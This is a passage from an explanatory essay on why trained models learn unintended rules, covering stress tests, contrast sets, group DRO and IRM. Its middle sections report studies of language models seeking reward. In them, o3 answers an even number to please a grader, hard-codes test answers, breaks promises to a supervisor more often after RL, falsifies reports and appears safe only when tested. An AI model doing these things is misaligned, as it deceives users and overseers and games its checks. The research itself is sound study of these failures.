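GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when mistakes carried a small penalty and the worst when the penalty was large. The researchers conclude that more capable models can make people overconfident, but the evidence for this reversal is weak. At the 99% threshold, wrong answers get nearly all the weight, and the scores imply that for every model, people would have been a little over 60% confident, on average, about questions it got wrong. The models differ by only about one percentage point. The beliefs are also predictions from a survey about hypothetical models, and people who use a model every day may learn its weak spots. The failed inferences are still real, and they show that people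 can't tell from a few good answers which rule produced them.

### The coin at the end of the level

A classifier that has learned the wrong rule gives wrong labels. An agent can fail in a worse way, because it acts in pursuit of a goal and the feature it has learned may serve as that goal. Agents usually learn by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one.

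In the standard example, published in 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin (as described in Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

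"Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward in every training level, just as shape and ground fitted the photographs equally well. In the new levels, the agent still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but it headed for the right-hand end instead of the intended goal, the coin.

Image networks tend to rely on whichever features are easiest to extract, such as a large background, and agents seem to do something similar. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, in over 100 different ways, and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive how the agents generalise.

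### Pleasing the grader

In CoinRun, a few levels with the coin elsewhere would show that the agent had learned the wrong goal. Language models now learn by RL from graders, automated processes that score their outputs, for instance by running tests on their code. A model may learn to do what the user wants or what the grader rewards. Developers try to make these the same, so both goals usually lead to the same behaviour.

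In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but the input also contained a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4.

A reward-seeking model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each combination of the two.

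| | Reward hacking | No reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward-seeking** | A model decides to hard-code the answers to a program's tests because that will score higher | A model considers hard-coding the answers, but expects a grader to catch it and refrains |
| **No reward-seeking** | A boat in a video game spins in circles because that earns a high reward | A model solves a coding task as intended without thinking about reward |

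The two models that don't hack behave identically, but one of them would cheat if given evidence that the grader wouldn't notice. Telling them apart requires changing the information a model has about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes. This is like testing a classifier for counterfactual invariance, with the grader's preference as the factor that shouldn't affect behaviour.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains how the researchers did this. They couldn't simply describe the grader in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve the description or recognise a test. Instead they fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that treated the grader's preference as an established fact. At first they changed beliefs about one authority at a time, such as the grader or the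 users. But a model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt the style for their sake. They therefore made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader *G* prefers a style *f* while another authority *D*, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the style:

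rate of *f* (*G* prefers *f*, *D* doesn't) − rate of *f* (*D* prefers *f*, *G* doesn't).

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority for all three on short programming tasks. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers suspect that this version had learned its role poorly, since the original model already favoured the grader.

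They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a capabilities-focused o3 training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew as RL went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and mixed on others.

Few people care about a program's style, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

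| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The two columns together show that the model's honesty after RL depended on what it thought would earn reward. A developer who tested only the copies that thought honesty would be rewarded would miss this and conclude that RL had made the model more honest, since it broke 9% of its promises instead of 24%. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

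These checkpoints were unreleased, and the documents about honesty described situations much like the test, which may have made the effect larger. The result may also be specific to this training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and didn't find the effect. Training a model to cheat does seem to increase reward-seeking, at least in some models. On one measure of coding style, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to hack its reward. In a similar version of Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

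### The most stable predictor in training

Reward-seeking is a problem for the idea that more varied data would determine what a model learns. Suppose a model trains in three environments whose graders sometimes reject what the user wanted and reward something else. These invented figures show how often each goal earns the reward.

| Training environment | Do what the user wants | Do what the grader rewards |
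|---|---|---|
| Grader wrong in 2% of tasks | 98% | 100% |
| Grader wrong in 5% of tasks | 95% | 100% |
| Grader wrong in 10% of tasks | 90% | 100% |

The right-hand column is 100% by definition. Someone who looked for a predictor of reward that has the same relation to it in every environment, as Arjovsky and colleagues recommend for labels, would choose what the grader rewards and reject what the user wants. More environments wouldn't change this, because each one needs a grader. Better graders would help, because a flawed grader creates a structural conflict in which the best-scoring policy has to depart from the user's wishes. But even a perfect grader would leave the task underspecified, because satisfying the grader and doing what the user wants would both score 100%. The two goals would still lead to different behavior when the model works where nobody is grading.

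Varied training may even favour reward-seeking. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training episodes. If they all use one environment, the model can practise a habit that works only there in all 10,000. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 environments, the model can practise each local habit in only 100 episodes, but it can still practise a habit that works everywhere in all 10,000. Working out what the grader rewards is one such habit. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits of a model more common, which could help researchers test arguments like this one.

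Careful reasoning and a sincere wish to help also work across environments, so the argument doesn't favour reward-seeking over them. A model that wants to help doesn't have to work out what the grader is looking for, which may make its goal easier to learn. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that fit training equally well, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. It mentions inoculation prompting, a technique meant to reduce the conflict between what developers intend and what training rewards, so that a well-intentioned model loses little reward by acting on its intentions.

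Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI also used RL to directly reward truthfulness, fairness and other beneficial traits in realistic situations, to study whether the good behaviour would carry over to situations outside the training. Good benchmark scores alone couldn't show whether it did, because a model that seeks reward would also do well on a benchmark it recognised. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that, in controlled tests, a hidden shortcut sometimes became more common while a model's ordinary score stayed the same or improved. One shortcut was to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests.

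Penalising bad behaviour has the same weakness. If a reward-seeker loses reward for breaking a promise, it may learn only that this grader checks promises.

### Natural abstractions

There is also a theoretical argument for hoping that models already share our expectations. In 2021, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the natural abstraction hypothesis, which starts from the observation that most details of a physical system don't matter at a distance. For example, predicting how a gas will push on a piston requires its temperature and pressure, but not the position of each molecule. The hypothesis is that most systems have such short summaries, that human concepts largely correspond to them, and that a wide variety of capable learners will arrive at the same ones. If so, a capable model would have roughly our concept of a cow because the world makes that concept useful.

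In later work with David Lorell, Wentworth made part of this precise. Take two parts of a system, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, such as an animal's head and its hindquarters. A summary Λ, such as the animal's species, is natural in the ideal case if it meets two conditions:

1. Once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other.
2. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

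Any two summaries that meet both conditions carry the same information. Suppose Λ′ is another such summary, so it can be worked out from *X*<sub>1</sub> alone and from *X*<sub>2</sub> alone. The two parts are independent given Λ, so both can determine Λ′ only if Λ fixes it. By the same argument, Λ′ fixes Λ. Two learners that each find a natural summary of the same parts have therefore found the same one, whatever their internal design.

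The proof assumes that a natural summary exists and that both learners receive the same inputs and assign them the same probabilities. Birds that see colours invisible to us may group feathers in ways that we can't. Some concepts also depend on human purposes. A weed, for example, is a plant that a gardener doesn't want, so no summary of the plant alone would separate weeds from flowers.

The evidence from trained networks is mixed. Large vision networks now rely more on shape than on texture, as people do, which fits the hypothesis. Non-robust features fit it less well, because networks of different designs learn many of the same ones and people hardly see them. Language models have many human concepts, but they learned from text that people wrote using those concepts, so they are a poor test of what an independent learner would discover.

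Even if the hypothesis is true, it concerns which concepts a model has, not which ones it relies on. Pasture meets the two conditions about as well as cow does, since any two patches of a meadow each show that it is a meadow. A network could have exactly the human concepts of both and still answer "cow" whenever it sees pasture. The same problem arises with graders. Højmark and colleagues call the user, the developer and the grader natural abstractions that any capable model has strong reason to represent, and they rely on this when they write documents about all three. A model can understand both what its user wants and what its grader rewards, and this understanding doesn't determine which one it will act on.

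## Stating expectations through data and tests

Once an expectation is precise enough to be falsifiable, a developer can test a finished model against it, or build it into the training data or the loss to make a model more likely to meet it. Both approaches require knowing something in advance, such as which property shouldn't matter or how the labels came about.

### Stress tests

A stress test evaluates a model on inputs chosen to check an expectation that ordinary test accuracy doesn't check. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish stratified, shifted and contrastive tests.

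A stratified test divides an ordinary test set into groups by some property, such as skin type, and compares the model's scores across them. It uses real examples, but each one needs a label for that property. Small groups give imprecise scores, and a group may score lower simply because its cases are harder.

In a shifted test, all the examples come from conditions different from those in the training data, such as another hospital or pixelated photographs. The developer needs to know what kind of change to expect. The test shows how far accuracy falls but often not why, because another hospital differs in its patients, machines and practices all at once.

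A contrastive test compares the model's answers to versions of the same input that differ in one property, like the photographs of moles with and without ink. This links a change in the answer to that property. However, somebody has to produce the second version, which is easy when the property is ink on skin but hard when it is the racial signal in an X-ray.

### From an expert's sentence to a pass mark

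Suppose an airline wants a program to sort passengers' messages into positive, neutral and negative. An employee who has read thousands of them might say, "It doesn't matter which city they mention." Turning that sentence into a test takes five decisions.

| Decision | Answer for this expectation |
|---|---|
| What changes? | The name of the place |
| What stays the same? | Every other word |
| Which inputs? | 500 real messages that mention a place |
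| When does one message fail? | The predicted label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1 |
| When does the program pass? | At most one of the 500 messages fails |

The messages don't need labels, because the test only compares the program's answers with each other. The rule for a single message comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which reports a similar test of three commercial services. Changing the place made Microsoft's service fail on 7.0% of messages, Amazon's on 14.8% and Google's on 20.8%. *Beyond Accuracy* sets no pass mark, so the one in the table is an illustration. A program with a true failure rate of 1% would have a 4% chance of meeting that mark.

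The employee should also read some of the edited messages, because a new place can change the meaning. The single-message rule is also lenient, because a message passes if its label stays the same, even when the probability of "negative" falls from 0.95 to 0.55. That is fine for counting complaints, but not for using the probability to decide which ones to answer first.

A program that calls every message negative would pass this test perfectly. The airline therefore also needs tests in which the answer should change.

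### Checklists

Ribeiro and colleagues offer a method, CheckList, for writing many such tests. The developer draws up a table with a row for each ability the task requires, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

- **Minimum functionality:** simple examples with known answers.
- **Invariance:** changes that should not affect the answer, such as a different city.
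- **Directional expectation:** changes that should move the answer a certain way, or at least not the opposite way. For example, adding "You are lame" should not make a message more positive.

The developer produces many examples by writing a template, such as "I didn't love the ___", and filling the gap with words from a list. A language model can suggest the words. The table shows how often the three services and two research models failed some of these tests.

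| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" should not be negative | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" should not be negative | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Adding an insult should not raise the score | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

These systems date from 2019 and 2020, and current language models would handle such sentences far better. But the results show how much an ordinary test can miss. BERT was 91.5% accurate on the ordinary test sentences that contained a negation. Another model, which answered questions about short texts, wrongly named the man 89.1% of the time when a text said that a man was not a doctor and a woman was. With the sexes reversed, it made the corresponding mistake only 3.2% of the time.

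The failure rate on a template differs from the rate customers would see, because few customers write sentences like those in the template. Passing a test is also weak evidence. When the commercial services passed a simple fairness test, Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the services were not unfair enough to fail it.

### Contrast sets

An invariance test can reveal that a model uses something it shouldn't. To find out whether a model neglects something it should use, one can make a small edit that changes the right answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that the people who build a data set do this themselves:

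1. List the abilities that the data set should measure.
2. Pick examples from the test set.
3. Edit each one by hand so that the right answer changes but most of the wording stays, along with any misleading clues in it.
4. Record the new answers, without looking at any model's output while editing.
5. Give the model credit only if it gets the original and all the edited versions right. Gardner and colleagues call this score consistency.

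A caption that correctly describes two dogs becomes false if "two" changes to "three". Most edits took one to three minutes, so a thousand examples would take 17 to 50 hours. Grammatical analysis took about 15 minutes per example.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten data sets, and the models of the time did worse on the edited examples in all ten. The table shows three data sets in which each original example had one edited version. The last column is the product of the two accuracies, which is roughly the consistency we would expect if a model's mistakes on the two versions were unrelated.

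| Task | Originals | Edited | Consistency | If mistakes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% | 79% |
| Applying a text to a new situation | 47.7% | 32.5% | 17.6% | 16% |
| Attaching a phrase to the right word | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% | 30% |

In the first two rows, consistency adds little information beyond the accuracies. In the third it is much lower than expected, which suggests that the program often gave the same answer to both versions and so got one wrong. For example, it had to attach "with" to either "demanded" or "talks" in "They demanded talks with great urgency" and in "They demanded talks with local US commanders". Gardner and colleagues conclude that it relied mostly on which word "with" usually attaches to, and made little use of the words that came after "with".

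The edited examples weren't much harder for people. When the researchers tested themselves on four of the data sets, their accuracy on film reviews was 94.3% for the originals and 93.9% for the edited versions. The largest drop was 6.8 points, on questions about who or what a passage refers to. As with CheckList, failing a contrast set proves that a model doesn't meet the expectation, but passing can't prove that it does, because nobody can write every possible edit.

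### Edited training examples

Edited pairs can also go into the training data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa. The edited text had to fit its new label and stay coherent, with no unnecessary changes. Each review took about five minutes to edit and cost $0.65. The whole study, which also covered pairs of sentences, cost $10,778.

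The workers only had to recognise what makes a review positive or negative, not which words might mislead a model. Any text they left unchanged then appeared once with each label. If a worker makes a negative review of a horror film positive but keeps the word "horror", that word no longer helps to predict the label.

The table shows the accuracy of BERT and of a linear model that uses individual words.

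| Training reviews | Linear, on originals | Linear, on edited | BERT, on originals | BERT, on edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both together (3,400) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

Training on edited reviews alone reverses the problem, because if most horror reviews were negative, most edited horror reviews are positive. Compared with training on the same number of original reviews, training on original and edited reviews together lowered scores on original reviews by less than two points and raised scores on edited ones by 33 points (linear) or 9 points (BERT). Models trained on the combined set also did better in 14 of 15 comparisons on reviews and messages from Amazon, Yelp and Twitter, so the benefit wasn't limited to reviews that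 the workers had edited.

Edited examples may not help with every task, however. Huang, Liu and Bowman reported in 2020 that edited examples did not help models generalize better than unedited ones in judging how two sentences relate.

One weakness is that workers disagree about what needs changing. When two workers edited the same review, they both changed only about a quarter of the places that either one changed. A real clue that a worker leaves alone will look irrelevant in the combined data. Kaushik and colleagues list "minutes" among the seemingly irrelevant words that predicted a bad review before the data were combined, but such a word can be a real clue, as Qu and colleagues found with products that last only five minutes.

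Small edits also tend to be simplistic. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger, more natural changes. Adding the edited examples to the training data improved accuracy on data from both familiar and new sources, and in some settings worked better than adding human edits.

### Training for the worst group

Someone who already suspects a particular feature can label it instead of editing it out. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training examples into groups, one for each combination of the true label and the suspect feature. With birds on land or water, this makes four groups. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Their method, group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

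min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>g</sub> L<sub>g</sub>(θ),

where L<sub>g</sub>(θ) is the average loss in group *g*. The model needs the group labels only during training.

This can change which predictor is best. In the earlier example of a structural conflict, the background indicated the right label in 95% of the photographs and the animal's shape did so in 85%.

| Predictor | Average loss | Loss where the background matches | Loss where it misleads |
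|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues, combined as well as possible | 0.14 | 0.05 | 1.95 |
| Shape alone | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Ordinary training favours the first predictor, while worst-group training favours the second, which is the one the person expects to be stable. Labelling the groups therefore leads the model to use the predictor the person expects, with a known increase in average loss.

During training, the program gives each group a weight. After each example, it raises the weight of that example's group by an amount that grows with the loss, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the model in proportion to the group's weight, so groups with high losses gradually gain influence.

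Waterbirds has 4,795 training photographs, of which only 56 show waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues compared three ways of training on them.

| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| All groups sampled equally often | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Worst-group | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Most of the improvement came from balancing the groups, which is simpler than worst-group training. But on a task about pairs of sentences, balancing lowered accuracy in the worst group from 66.4% to 64.8%, while worst-group training raised it to 77.7%.

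Worst-group training fails if the network memorises its training data. Once the network has memorised all 56 unusual photographs, the loss in every group is close to zero, so the objective has almost nothing left to reduce. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise hair colour, ordinary and worst-group training both scored 41.1% in the worst group when the network trained for a long time with the usual settings. Stopping early raised worst-group training's score to 88.3%, and a strong penalty on large weights raised it to 86.7%.

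Newer methods need less information. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared their method, MARLA, with 24 others. MARLA starts from an ordinarily trained model, finds examples for which the model gives the right label a low probability, and learns a small correction from them. Without group labels, it reached 90.1% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 69.1% for ordinary training. That is close to the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reached, though the set-ups differed. MARLA relies on the original model making mistakes that reveal which features it uses, so it couldn't help if every cow in the data stood on grass. Gourabathina and colleagues say that methods with group labels can still be preferable when someone knows all the relevant groups.

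Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, made the task harder by using little data and very strong misleading correlations, which also affected the examples used to choose each method's settings. The need for group labels was a serious obstacle, and there were too few unusual examples to choose settings reliably. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than group DRO. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds generated counterfactual images to the training data. Bender helped develop it, and the study used group DRO to repair an already biased model instead of training with it from the start, so the comparison may understate what group DRO can do.

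### One classifier for every environment

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, requires a label only for the environment each example came from. The developer doesn't have to name a suspect feature, but must believe that the unwanted correlations differ between environments and the wanted ones don't.

Invariance is hard to enforce exactly, so in practice IRM adds a penalty to the usual loss. Let R<sup>e</sup>(Φ) be the average loss of a model Φ in environment *e*, and let *w* be a number that multiplies the model's output. Training minimises

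Σ<sub>e</sub> [ R<sup>e</sup>(Φ) + λ · (slope of R<sup>e</sup>(*w*·Φ) at *w* = 1)² ].

If scaling the model's output up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope of that loss with respect to the scale isn't zero, and the training objective adds a penalty weighted by λ.

In the earlier example with a cause *X*<sub>1</sub> and an effect *X*<sub>2</sub>, the predictor IRM selects depends on λ. Predicting from the cause alone gives squared errors that add up to 30 over the two environments, with no penalty. The rule 0.06*X*<sub>1</sub> + 0.94*X*<sub>2</sub> has a total error of 1.9, and its squared slopes, which λ multiplies, add up to 0.65. The IRM objective is therefore lower for the cause alone than for this rule only if λ is above about 43.

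Even a perfectly enforced constraint may not be enough. Suppose a computer scores each photograph for grass and for fences, with equal noise everywhere. These invented figures show the average scores for cows. Camels get the same scores with the opposite sign.

| | First country | Second country | New country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Fences | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Grass + fences | 4 | 4 | −2 |

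Neither score alone predicts equally well in both of the first two countries, but their sum does, so the sum appears invariant. Its predictions are usually wrong in the new country.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved in 2021 that in a linear model with no more training environments than unstable features, some predictor uses those features, satisfies the constraint of invariant risk minimization (IRM) exactly, and has a lower training loss than the intended predictor. IRM works in that model if there are more environments and they differ enough. But a photograph may have thousands of unstable features, and few developers have data from that many environments, such as different hospitals. For non-linear models, they proved that a predictor can come very close to satisfying IRM in training and still behave like an ordinarily trained one on data that differ enough from the training data.

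Experiments have also been disappointing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) compared IRM and other methods with ordinary training on seven image data sets, choosing the settings for each with equal care. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. They stressed that how a developer chooses settings is part of the method, since the new environment isn't available to test on. For example, in Gourabathina and colleagues' results for heart patients, IRM scored 89.9% in the worst group when they chose its settings without group labels, but 44.8% when they chose them using patients' age groups. Ordinary training scored over 90% in both cases.

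Ye and colleagues describe EIIL, one of IRM's many successors, which infers the environments when nobody has labelled them. This saves labour, but the environments no longer reflect what a person knows about where the data came from.

### Penalties that depend on the causes

Veitch and colleagues use a similar penalty to encourage counterfactual invariance. The analyst has to name the factor *Z* that shouldn't matter, record it for each training example, and know whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

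Their penalties use maximum mean discrepancy, a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. The marginal penalty compares the model's predictions for examples with *Z* = 0 and *Z* = 1. The conditional penalty makes the same comparison separately for each true label and adds up the results. Training minimises the usual loss plus λ times the penalty. As with the corresponding signs of invariance, the marginal penalty suits helpful votes that share a common cause with *Z*, and the conditional penalty suits star ratings.

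To check that this works, Veitch and colleagues planted a false clue in Amazon reviews. They altered the words "the" and "a" according to a random variable *Z*, which they linked to the star rating. They trained BERT models with different penalties, then switched the clue to see whether the predicted rating changed. With the conditional penalty, the right one for this task, it changed for as few as 1.4% of reviews, with little effect on accuracy. With the marginal penalty, the lowest share was 2.8%, and strong penalties reduced accuracy.

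They also used real differences in sentiment. One model predicted whether readers would find a review helpful, and another predicted whether a product had the category tag "Clothing". In the training data, both labels were less common among positive reviews. An ordinary model relied on this correlation so much that it predicted helpfulness worse than guessing once the correlation had reversed strongly enough. Models with the matching penalty performed much better after the reversal, but were somewhat less accurate under the original conditions.

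In a task about pairs of sentences, the word "not" misleadingly suggests that the two sentences contradict each other. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst group, but the marginal penalty didn't help. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model became perfectly invariant but useless because it gave every pair the same answer.

The wrong penalty can do harm because a good predictor can't satisfy it. Suppose again that 80% of romance reviews and 40% of horror reviews are favourable, and that the two genres are equally common. The marginal penalty pushes the model to predict "favourable" equally often for both, but any model that does so will be wrong for at least 20% of reviews. A model can equalise its predictions by detecting the genre and adjusting for it, which makes it *more* dependent on genre. This may be why the marginal penalty made the clothing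 model more sensitive to changes in sentiment.

If the analyst chooses correctly and certain assumptions hold, the best invariant predictor in the training data is provably also the best invariant predictor in the new conditions. These assumptions include that the labels stay equally common and that only the non-causal link between *Z* and the label changes. A predictor that isn't invariant may still do better in the new conditions.

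### Asking a person which predictor is right

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, let the person wait until there is something to choose between. Their method is for underspecified tasks:

1. Build a network with several outputs, called heads, that share most of their layers, and train every head to fit the labelled examples.
2. At the same time, run the heads on unlabelled examples from the new conditions, and penalise them if one head's answers help to predict another's.
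3. Find new examples on which the heads disagree, ask a person for the right labels, and keep the head that agrees with the person.

Training several networks with different seeds may not be enough. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, networks trained this way all relied on the same simple feature.

The penalty in step 2 is the mutual information between the heads' answers, which is zero when the answers are independent. In one example, four rules fit a training set with only cows on grass and camels on sand, and the unlabelled photographs show each animal on each kind of ground equally often.

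| Rules that the two heads follow | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| Both follow the shape | 1 bit |
| One follows the shape, the other says "cow" only if both cues indicate a cow | 0.31 bits |
| One says "cow" if both cues indicate a cow, the other if either does | 0.12 bits |
| One follows the shape, the other follows the ground | 0 bits |

The penalty therefore favours one head that uses the shape and one that uses the ground. A person can then choose between them by recognising the cow in a single photograph taken on a beach, even if they hadn't thought of beaches beforehand.

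The unlabelled photographs must include such cases, or the heads will have no examples on which to make different predictions. If there are many misleading cues, none of the heads may use the right one. The method also doesn't resolve a structural conflict, because every head is trained to fit the labels and the misleading feature improves that fit. The pneumonia records pose a further problem because nobody can say what would have happened to each asthmatic patient without special care.

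### Expectations nobody stated

Each of these methods covers only the expectations that someone thought to state, or recognised when a disagreement revealed them. A test that swaps cities doesn't check what happens when the passenger's name changes, and worst-group training with labels for land and water doesn't account for the season.

Gourabathina and colleagues prove a version of this for worst-group training. In any population made up of several groups, there is at least one group for which, if it is left out, either ordinary training is already optimal for the remaining groups or some solution that is optimal for them treats the omitted group worse than ordinary training does. This doesn't mean that every omitted group is treated worse.

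In practice, omitted groups sometimes benefit. Gourabathina and colleagues trained models to detect toxic comments, telling each method about only one group that the comments might mention. They then measured accuracy in the group where it was lowest, out of all the groups, including those they hadn't named.

| Method | Told about Black people | Told about LGBTQ people | Told about Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|
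| Ordinary training | 48.0% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| Balancing toxic and harmless comments | 62.8% | 63.1% | 61.5% |
| Group DRO | 66.7% | 62.9% | 63.3% |

Group DRO did much better than ordinary training, but most of the gain probably had little to do with the group specified in training. Retraining the classifier on a balanced mix of toxic and harmless comments did nearly as well, and that method uses the specified group only to choose settings.

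A short checklist can help people think of more expectations. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 serious bugs. Those given a list of abilities to consider, such as negation and the order of events, found 5.5, and those also given templates found 6.2. These averages are rough, with only six people in each condition, but the list seems to have mattered more than the templates.

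The team behind Microsoft's sentiment service already tested it extensively and added tests whenever customers reported problems. In a five-hour session with CheckList, they still thought of about 30 tests and found many bugs they hadn't known about. They also added abilities to the list of what to test, such as understanding complaints that depend on what a customer takes for granted, like "There was no air conditioning".

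## Stating expectations inside the model

A person can also state an expectation about the model's computation. The developer can penalise a model for using an input that an expert has ruled out, choose a kind of model that an expert can read and correct, or delete part of a trained network. Some of these methods work even when every training example fits the shortcut as well as the intended rule, because a person's judgement of what the model uses replaces the examples that would distinguish the two. All of these methods require someone who can see or name what the model uses.

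### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ask an expert to mark the inputs that should not matter. Let *A*<sub>nd</sub> be 1 if input *d*, such as a pixel, should be irrelevant in example *n*, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

−Σ<sub>n</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> *y*<sub>nk</sub> ln *ŷ*<sub>nk</sub> + λ<sub>1</sub> Σ<sub>n</sub> Σ<sub>d</sub> ( *A*<sub>nd</sub> · ∂/∂*x*<sub>nd</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> ln *ŷ*<sub>nk</sub> )² + λ<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> θ<sub>i</sub>²

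where *ŷ*<sub>nk</sub> is the probability that the model gives to class *k*, and *y*<sub>nk</sub> is 1 for the right class. The first sum is the usual cross-entropy loss, and the last discourages large weights. The middle sum measures how steeply the model's log-probabilities change when a marked input changes slightly. Unmarked inputs add nothing to it, so the expert can mark only some of the examples.

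Suppose a model computes *z* = 2 × shape + 3 × grass and gives "cow" the probability *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). If the expert has marked grass, the slope inside the penalty is 3(1 − 2*p*). For a cow with *p* = 0.99, the squared slope is 8.6, while the cross-entropy is only 0.01. Even a small λ<sub>1</sub> therefore pushes the weight on grass towards zero. With two classes, the penalty is zero at *p* = 0.5, where a small change in grass could change the answer, so only examples on which the model is more confident push the weight down.

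To test the method, Ross and colleagues put a small grey square in a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. The same network scores 96% on test digits without squares, and it reached about that level once the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant.

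In another experiment, each image followed two rules, one about its corner pixels and one about the middle of its top row. The network learned the corner rule every time the researchers retrained it, but learned the top-row rule when they marked the corners. They had to mark about 5% of the examples, or just 50 examples (0.2%) if every training batch included some of the marked ones.

An expert who doesn't know what to mark can use the program to generate alternatives. It trains a network, marks the inputs with the steepest slopes, and trains another network that has to avoid them. After a few rounds, the expert can choose among networks that are accurate for different reasons. With the grey squares, one extra round restored normal accuracy, though some networks in later rounds began to use the squares again.

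The penalty covers only very small changes to the input, because it acts on a slope. A network's output can be flat around every training image and still differ between a light square and a dark one. A feature is also hard to mark if it has no fixed place in the image. Delzer and Bender tested a later method, RR-ClArC, which penalises sensitivity to a direction in the network's activations instead of to pixels, so the feature can appear anywhere. But finding that direction requires examples labelled by whether they have the feature.

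Choosing λ<sub>1</sub> is also difficult, because if the held-back data contain the same shortcut, a model trained without the penalty will score best on them. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ<sub>1</sub> until the penalty is about as large as the cross-entropy.

### Models an expert can edit

With a table of patients' ages, temperatures and diagnoses, a developer can use a model that experts can read directly. An additive model adds up one contribution from each column:

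score = *b* + *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *f*<sub>k</sub>(*x*<sub>k</sub>).

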